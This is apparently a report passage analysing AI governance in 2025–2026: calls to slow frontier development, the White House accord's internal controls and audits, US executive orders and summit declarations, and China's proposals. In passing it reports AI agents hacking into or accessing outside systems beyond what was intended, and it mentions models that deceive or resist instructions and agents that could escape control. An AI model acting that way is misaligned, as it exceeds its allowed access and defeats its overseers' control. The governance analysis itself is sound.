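In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar call on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with much the same access as employees, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but it did not commit to slowing down.

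The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can hold back a particular model by itself, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that a careful company that keeps holding back will fall behind the others.

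Executives can sincerely call for a limit while their companies continue to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gains from a rule that stops everybody but loses if it stops alone.

They may also have less admirable reasons. A common slowdown would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. Rules can burden small companies more than large ones, and a company that helps write them can make sure it can comply. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In early August the White House invited the major developers to a meeting about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the result.

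Outsiders can look at which burdens a company accepts before its rivals do, though they cannot read its executives' motives. Giving evaluators real access is one such burden, because they will see things the company would prefer to keep private. It could also help the other companies, because credible reports from inside a rival's laboratory would give them some reason to believe in its restraint. By the autumn, however, there was little sign of restraint in the pace of development. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it advertised that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Both companies had said that pacing would make sense, but Bloomberg described them as locked in a "heated battle".

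### What six companies promised at the White House

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and Musk signed for his AI company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

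Some accounts call the same document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives both names, one as the title of the agreement and the other as the heading under which Trump posted it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses only the longer name but lists the same six companies and four-point plan.

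Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

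The first layer covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also responds to the summer's incidents with a promise that companies will make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This is the most concrete of the promises because it concerns a result rather than a procedure. The owner of a system may notice when an agent breaks in, but a company can skip a risk assessment without anyone outside knowing. Still, OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, and many of them had probably not noticed it.

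The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments because it adds an independent outside check. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained one on its own, so a competent auditor in every company would change behaviour. But the auditor checks only whether the controls operate as intended. The accord is weaker than Seoul because none of its four layers requires a company to set a threshold, stop a training run or withhold a model. The strongest duty is to see that problems are "remediated", and the company can decide what that means.

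The accord also leaves each company in charge of its own audits. The company chooses its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They said they would meet regularly to establish standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the signatories set no consequences for a breach.

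In July 2023 President Biden secured similar promises on safety and security from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed the new accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. The accord is more tentative about legislation. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

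### Deadlines set in December

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days run from the charter's adoption, they end in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

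Task force members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
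| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The dates make the promises easier to check, because a company will either have an auditor in January or not. But the accord required little in its first three months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks before its deadline for hiring the auditor. A committee of each company's own board will judge whether the company has kept the accord.

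### Is self-regulation enough?

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, whereas a bill would first have to pass Congress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The administration also prefers this approach on principle. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulating them.

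Flexibility also matters because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and a detailed law passed today could lock in a poor method. Broad pre-release requirements could also burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. If the companies develop standards first, legislators can copy the ones that have worked.

Existing law may supply some of the missing penalties. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that security laws would punish companies that neglected these problems. The pauses give this argument some support, since companies reacted quickly when their own models caused harm. Safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Liability works fairly well for a break-in that somebody can investigate and repair, but it offers much less protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that left no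 functioning court to hear the case.

The choice of auditor is another weakness. An auditor paid by a company has a reason not to offend it, and one that reports only to the company cannot warn anybody else. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the audits but wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That modest change to the text would have a large effect, because an official with legal powers would then learn what the board learns. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes something between the accord and a licensing system. Under his plan, which Biometric Update summarizes, a developer would confidentially notify a regulator when a model combined serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure, and evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest.

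Politics may explain part of the accord's appeal. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the signing, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, and midterm elections were five weeks away. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the White House meeting seemed to show a government listening to people's concerns without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation.

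The history of oil tankers suggests that the accord lacks an enforcer. Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, as they could with a tanker's ballast tanks, but the companies and the White House have named no one to act as the ports did when they could detain a ship. The June directive suggests that the government could play that role, and the signatories know it. So far, the administration has not linked that power to the accord, and none of the six companies has promised to slow down if the others do.

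## The US refusal to sign in Paris in 2025 and US policy since

The White House accord is between a president and six American companies. Abroad, the Trump administration's best-known act on AI safety is its refusal to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. About sixty governments signed, including China's, but Britain also declined. The United States has remained engaged since then. It signed the next summit's declaration a year later, and in November 2026 it led nine partners in signing one of its own.

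### What the Paris statement contained

France, the host, moved the focus away from that of the Bletchley summit, which Britain had limited to 100 people and the risks of frontier models. More than 1,000 people attended in Paris, and President Macron used the summit to promote investment in French AI. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the signatories' aims, which were to widen access to AI, protect jobs, make the technology sustainable and strengthen international cooperation on governing it.

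The signatories agreed on few concrete steps. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work, and more attention to AI's environmental impact, but no substantial commitments. None of these steps affects whether a developer trains or releases a frontier model.

Advocates of AI safety disliked the text for that reason. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Paris was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, but CSIS notes that none presented its framework at the event. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participants discussed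 company frameworks and new security threats in hotels around the city. He adds that the organizers put the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred contributors, in a back room.

The US refusal did very little to reduce international safety commitments, because the statement contained hardly any. It mattered more as a signal of how the new administration would treat the next request.

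### Two refusals and their reasons

Britain repeatedly gave nearly the same explanation for not signing. Downing Street first said that the text did not reflect the government's position on opportunity and security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the fuller version in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, writing that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The government did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

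This amounts to a complaint that the text was too weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was unconvinced. He said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain's decision to join the New Delhi declaration a year later supports his doubt, because that text had no concrete commitments either. But days after Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the government's stated concern.

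The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette reported, so the available explanations come from people around the negotiations. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to RUSI, the Times reported during the summit that Washington had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If the Times was right, the United States was trying to keep the gravest safety concern out of a text that already said little about safety. The Americans apparently thought the statement went too far in governing AI, whereas Britain thought it too weak on security.

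### Vance's case against heavy regulation

The best public guide to American thinking is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on the last day of the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He set out four aims (*Remarks*, 2025): to keep American AI the world's standard and the US the preferred partner, to prevent excessive regulation from killing the industry as it takes off, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to make it create jobs.

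Vance opposed regulation partly because he thought restricting AI now would help the companies already in front, which can afford the lawyers. He said the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, leaves small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some block European users as a result. He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police misinformation. He warned that the US "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies.

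But Vance did not reject every international rule. He said that the United States did not want to act alone, and that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He also warned that buying cheap technology from an authoritarian state meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without asking a regulator first.

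### From safety to security

The Trump administration had already begun to act on this view at home. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it is the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It also gained the task of resisting foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

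The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, made winning a global race the aim of policy. It proposed spreading American AI among allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. An accompanying order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), promotes exports of the whole American "technology stack", from chips to applications. A December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links leadership in AI to American "dominance across many domains".

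Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows most precisely what the administration wants from developers. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a scheme with these parts:

- The government runs classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
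- A developer can ask for that decision while it is still developing a model.
- It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- Government and developer together choose partners who will get early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Congress could still create a licence, but agencies can't use the order as authority for one.

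The scheme could still change behaviour. With a month to test a model, the government may find a dangerous capability while few people have access, and a developer would be reckless to ignore it. But the tests cover cyber capability, so they might miss a model that deceives its users or resists instructions. The scheme also applies only when a developer plans to release a model. The developer does not have to tell the government before training a model or letting its own staff use it, although the summer's worst incidents occurred during internal testing.

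The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the software vulnerability clearinghouse it must set up. The analysts also see a broader shift from "safety", such as aligning AI with human values, to "security", which mostly means protecting AI and other systems from attackers.

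That shift has limits. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security that requires any system the security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The administration evidently accepts that a powerful model might not do what its operators want, but the requirement covers what agencies may use, not what companies may build.

Washington's June directive to Anthropic showed that it has more power over a developer than the order suggests. Developers that saw Anthropic switch off two models have a good reason to volunteer for early testing. The administration has refused to impose a standing duty on all developers but has kept the power to intervene against individual ones.

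### What the United States signed in New Delhi

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, led the US delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credited Vance with trying to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit on 20 February, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

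The next day the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China, Britain and the European Union. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) puts the first list of signatories at 86 countries and two international organizations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI, but its practical measures are voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities.

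Dislike of language about inclusion, the usual explanation for the US refusal in Paris, does not fully explain why the United States signed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one. The New Delhi text takes "welfare for all" as its guiding principle and calls for AI's benefits to be shared equitably. Its emphasis on national sovereignty probably helped. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance and offered American technology as the way to achieve it. The United States was also courting India as a customer and partner, so a second refusal would have been more awkward than the first.

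The US could reject global governance, as Kratsios did, and still sign the New Delhi declaration, because the declaration gave nobody any power to govern. Kratsios objected more to who would make the rules than to rules themselves. Brookings, another Washington think tank, notes in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that in the same speech he called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity" and said that the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

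The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the autumn of 2025. Washington rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, but the members of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, approved a pact on AI, according to *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second, which came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report is a scientific review that imposes no duties on anyone, so objections to burdensome regulation hardly apply to it. If governments are ever to agree on a danger threshold, they will need an account of the evidence that both Washington and Beijing accept, and the US decision made that harder to achieve.

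### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States organized itself, is the clearest evidence against US disengagement. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

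The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and communications networks. Sensitive technology means the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence for some participants, so not all of Washington's partners had to adopt its term.

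By the criteria this report applies to every commitment, this agreement is not strong, because the signatories agreed on no deadline, inspector or penalty for a breach. It could still affect AI safety in one way, by helping to protect frontier models from theft. The terms "software" and "knowledge" seem broad enough to include a model's parameters, and a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. Several governments working together could protect models better than Anthropic thought it could alone when it turned its strictest security measures into recommendations.

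The Pax Silica declaration protects the signatories' technology from outsiders but doesn't commit them to holding back their own developers. If it works, it may slow a rival, most obviously China, by making advanced inputs harder to obtain. The State Department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country. But China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrased her remarks.

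Other contacts that autumn also suggest that the US has not withdrawn from international discussions of AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended President Macron's November meeting on AI, and VOA reports that he planned to discuss with China how the two countries could warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Trump has said, "I don't mind guardrails."

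### Trump's speech in Shenzhen

Four days after the San Francisco signing, Trump addressed the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and that "we won't allow that to happen" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, led with the call for caution, while most headlines focused on the refusal.

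By opposing "anything to control" AI, Trump probably meant control by an international body or a foreign government, since the first promise in his own accord with the companies is internal controls. But he made no exception for a narrow agreement on the most dangerous models. At the same gathering, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in China's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

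### How good is the argument against global rules?

The administration's case is stronger than its slogans suggest. Nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and an international rule is harder to correct than a national one because many governments have to agree to the change. A global regulator would also have to satisfy states that want AI for censorship and surveillance. Without a way to inspect, it would restrain countries whose courts and press expose cheating more than countries where nobody can expose it. Slowing AI would also delay new medicines and higher incomes. Washington has also shown that it can act against a dangerous product without anyone's permission, through its order to Anthropic, which took effect far faster than any treaty could.

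Much of Vance's argument is persuasive against a large global bureaucracy, but it is weaker against a narrow rule for frontier developers. His examples were a privacy law and a law on online content, which affect thousands of businesses. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule written for them would not affect start-ups and graduate students. Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point in a RUSI commentary soon after Paris, arguing that cooperation limited to the most advanced models and their security risks would be less threatening to Vance's programme and should win American support more easily than another broad declaration.

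National controls also apply only within a country's borders, but an AI agent may cause harm beyond them. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that entered its Medicare statistics portal. Americans would be in the same position if a Chinese developer's agent escaped, and Washington could not shut it off by directive. The administration's response is to talk to Beijing directly, but the emergency mechanism the two sides discussed in September was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA.

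Announcing the refusal so flatly has another drawback. If the race is a trust dilemma, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other probably will. A president who tells an audience in China that he will not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI makes American restraint seem less likely, and an official policy of dominance makes it seem less likely still. Supporters of the refusal can reply that Beijing would not have believed an American promise of restraint anyway, at least without a way to check it. They may be right, but that is a reason to work on verification, and a general refusal of global rules gives officials little reason to start.

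### What Washington accepts and what it refuses

| Text or scheme | US position | What it asks of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Nothing specific |
| Second International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Did not back it | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Nothing binding |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Adopted | Voluntary access for the government before release |
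| White House accord, September 2026 | Brokered | Internal controls and an outside audit, both voluntary |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Led | No limit on its own models |

The strength of the texts does not explain these choices, because the Paris statement required no more of developers than the New Delhi declaration did. The United States will sign a general declaration that leaves each country free to set its own policy. It will lead agreements that protect American technology and help to sell it, and it accepts testing and audits when American companies volunteer for them and the results go to American officials or boards. It also seems willing to exchange warnings with China.

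The United States refuses to give an international body authority over AI, and it resists foreign laws that constrain American companies. At home it has so far declined to make developers obtain permission before they train or release a model. It signs, convenes and negotiates too much to be called disengaged, but it takes part only as long as nobody outside the country can slow its developers down.

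None of the texts in the table contained a reciprocal limit with China covering only the most dangerous training runs and open to inspection. Such a limit would fall somewhere between what Washington accepts and what it refuses. Trump's words in Shenzhen suggest that he would reject it, although he was speaking about "globalist" regulation, not a deal between two governments.

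## China's governance proposals and its rejection of a slowdown

China has proposed more international AI rules than the United States, but its proposals would require little of the companies that train frontier models, and several would spread the technology faster. China still appeared more willing to accept international rules in Shenzhen, where Xi Jinping asked for coordination on AI risks while Trump promised to let nobody control AI.

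### What China has proposed

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest statement of the Chinese position. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued it in July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text. Most of its 13 points are about growth, and the plan calls for governments and companies to experiment boldly, build data centres and power supplies faster, share data and remove barriers to technology.

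Only the plan's tenth point deals mainly with safety. It recommends timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different levels of oversight for different systems, shared information about threats, and plans for emergencies. A frontier developer that followed these recommendations would test and report more, but it would not have to stop anything, because the plan sets no threshold at which models become too dangerous and gives nobody the job of checking them. The plan also has no signatories who could breach it, because the conference addressed it to "all parties".

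Under the plan's twelfth point, leading AI countries are to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which presumably means that one country would accept tests done in another. The plan presents this as help for developing countries, but it could matter more in future if China and the United States recognized each other's tests. Each would then learn something about the other's models, and this information makes restraint easier in a trust dilemma.

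China suggested a new international body at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

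China is the only founding member named in these reports that has a leading frontier developer. WAICO could therefore become a way to bind Chinese companies, but it has no authority over American ones. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims don't include inspecting developers or limiting what they train, and members would still have to write any rules for doing so.

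WAICO has some standing outside China's circle of partners. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Guterres added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Governments without a domestic frontier developer may prefer a seat at WAICO in Shanghai to leaving the decisions to Washington and a few companies.

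Xi presented WAICO the next day in a speech that mixed safety with other aims. He wanted people to be more aware of the risks and to keep AI under human control, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also objected to what he called the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026), a complaint about American limits on technology sales.

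He repeated the line about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The line refers to the danger that worries many safety researchers most, but it does not specify what a developer must do to keep control, who would judge whether the developer had succeeded, or whether the developer should stop training if it had not.

### Rules and pledges inside China

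China has binding AI rules at home. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying that AI is now formally part of the country's cybersecurity legislation.

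These duties begin when a company offers something to the public. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use, so they would not cover a dangerous training run or internal use of the resulting model. Trump's June 2026 order has much the same gap. Beijing surely has the power to stop a Chinese company, as Washington did with Anthropic, but these rules do not specify the level of capability at which it would do so.

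Guidance on severe risks is less binding. On 14 September 2026 the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and be more open about their work, but they made no promise like the one at Seoul to stop if they could not contain a risk.

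The most detailed Chinese plan for severe risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, does include a provision for halting a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring, but yellow models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, its deployment or both. Concordia AI's founder explains the organization's safety work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

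The laboratory then used the method to test existing models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found no model in the red zone but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about the ones Chinese companies release now. The framework is also voluntary, and a laboratory and a social enterprise cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it.

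The companies publish much less. None of the 12 frameworks METR counted was Chinese, and the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index all received an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, but they mainly measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how easily users could trick it into doing so. Those tests are closer to what Chinese regulators ask about than to tests of whether a model could escape control.

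A company that gets an F for what it publishes may still do testing. Chinese companies may share their results with their government but not with the public. However, American developers' own promises now depend on evidence about their rivals, and a private report to Beijing would not give them that evidence.

### The effort to catch up

China's industrial policy is more specific than its safety policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under its "AI Plus" programme for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xinhua valued the country's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and counted more than 6,200 AI companies. In July 2026 the state planning commission and other departments added a plan for international cooperation that covers data supply, access to computing power and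 open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Chips are China's weak point, partly because of US export controls, and Beijing wants to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. At the July conference Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips for large data centres and for training large models. InfoCom notes that Nvidia reported being effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, and that Nvidia said its absence had helped competitors build larger customer and developer bases. Some analysts think the controls sped up the self-reliance they were meant to prevent, an argument that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* discusses. Nobody can know how fast Chinese companies would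 have moved with free access to American chips.

Chinese developers have also gained users by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that Chinese models handled 56.72 trillion of its 115 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) in the first week of September 2026 and led American models for the nineteenth week in a row. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. But they show that many developers with a free choice pick a cheap Chinese model.

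Some Chinese scholars openly treat this as a contest for influence. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, proposes winning over developing countries first, a strategy he compares to Mao's encirclement of the cities from the countryside. In *China's AI Strategy*, he proposes using "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" early on to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He also thinks the American pursuit of superintelligence is a bubble that will burst and prefers specialized systems that earn money.

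A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and any of those people can remove its safeguards. A limit on dangerous models would therefore have to take effect before an open release. This makes testing before release more important in China than in the United States, but Chinese companies publish less about their testing.

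### What the Foreign Ministry answered in September 2026

According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to help pace the industry. Beijing had to respond publicly in September, after Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay.

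At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 14 September, a reporter asked in one question about both that appeal and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) gives the Chinese text of the two-sentence reply by the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun. He said all sides should promote AI that is open, inclusive, beneficial to everyone and used for good. He added that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and benefit nobody.

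Guo did not mention the pace of development. The next day another reporter asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. Guo answered that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve the measures that stop it getting out of control. He pointed to the new safety framework and argued that no country or company could find an effective solution alone. *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026) records no direct answer about biological weapons and no statement accepting or rejecting a slowdown.

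China's "rejection" is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because Guo named no condition under which China would slow down. *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, presents the answer as a plain refusal to pause and links it to Beijing's view of the race. It cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks Americans expect the winner to take everything, while Beijing expects to catch up even if the United States is first, as China did with smartphones and electric cars. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology made a similar point in January about the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies took the lead in consumer apps.

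If Chan is right, Beijing would lose less by holding back while America raced than Washington would by holding back while China raced, so China's payoff for being exploited in the earlier table is higher than 0. That ought to make restraint easier for China. But a government that sees AI as another consumer technology also expects less danger from a race, and so has less to gain from avoiding one.

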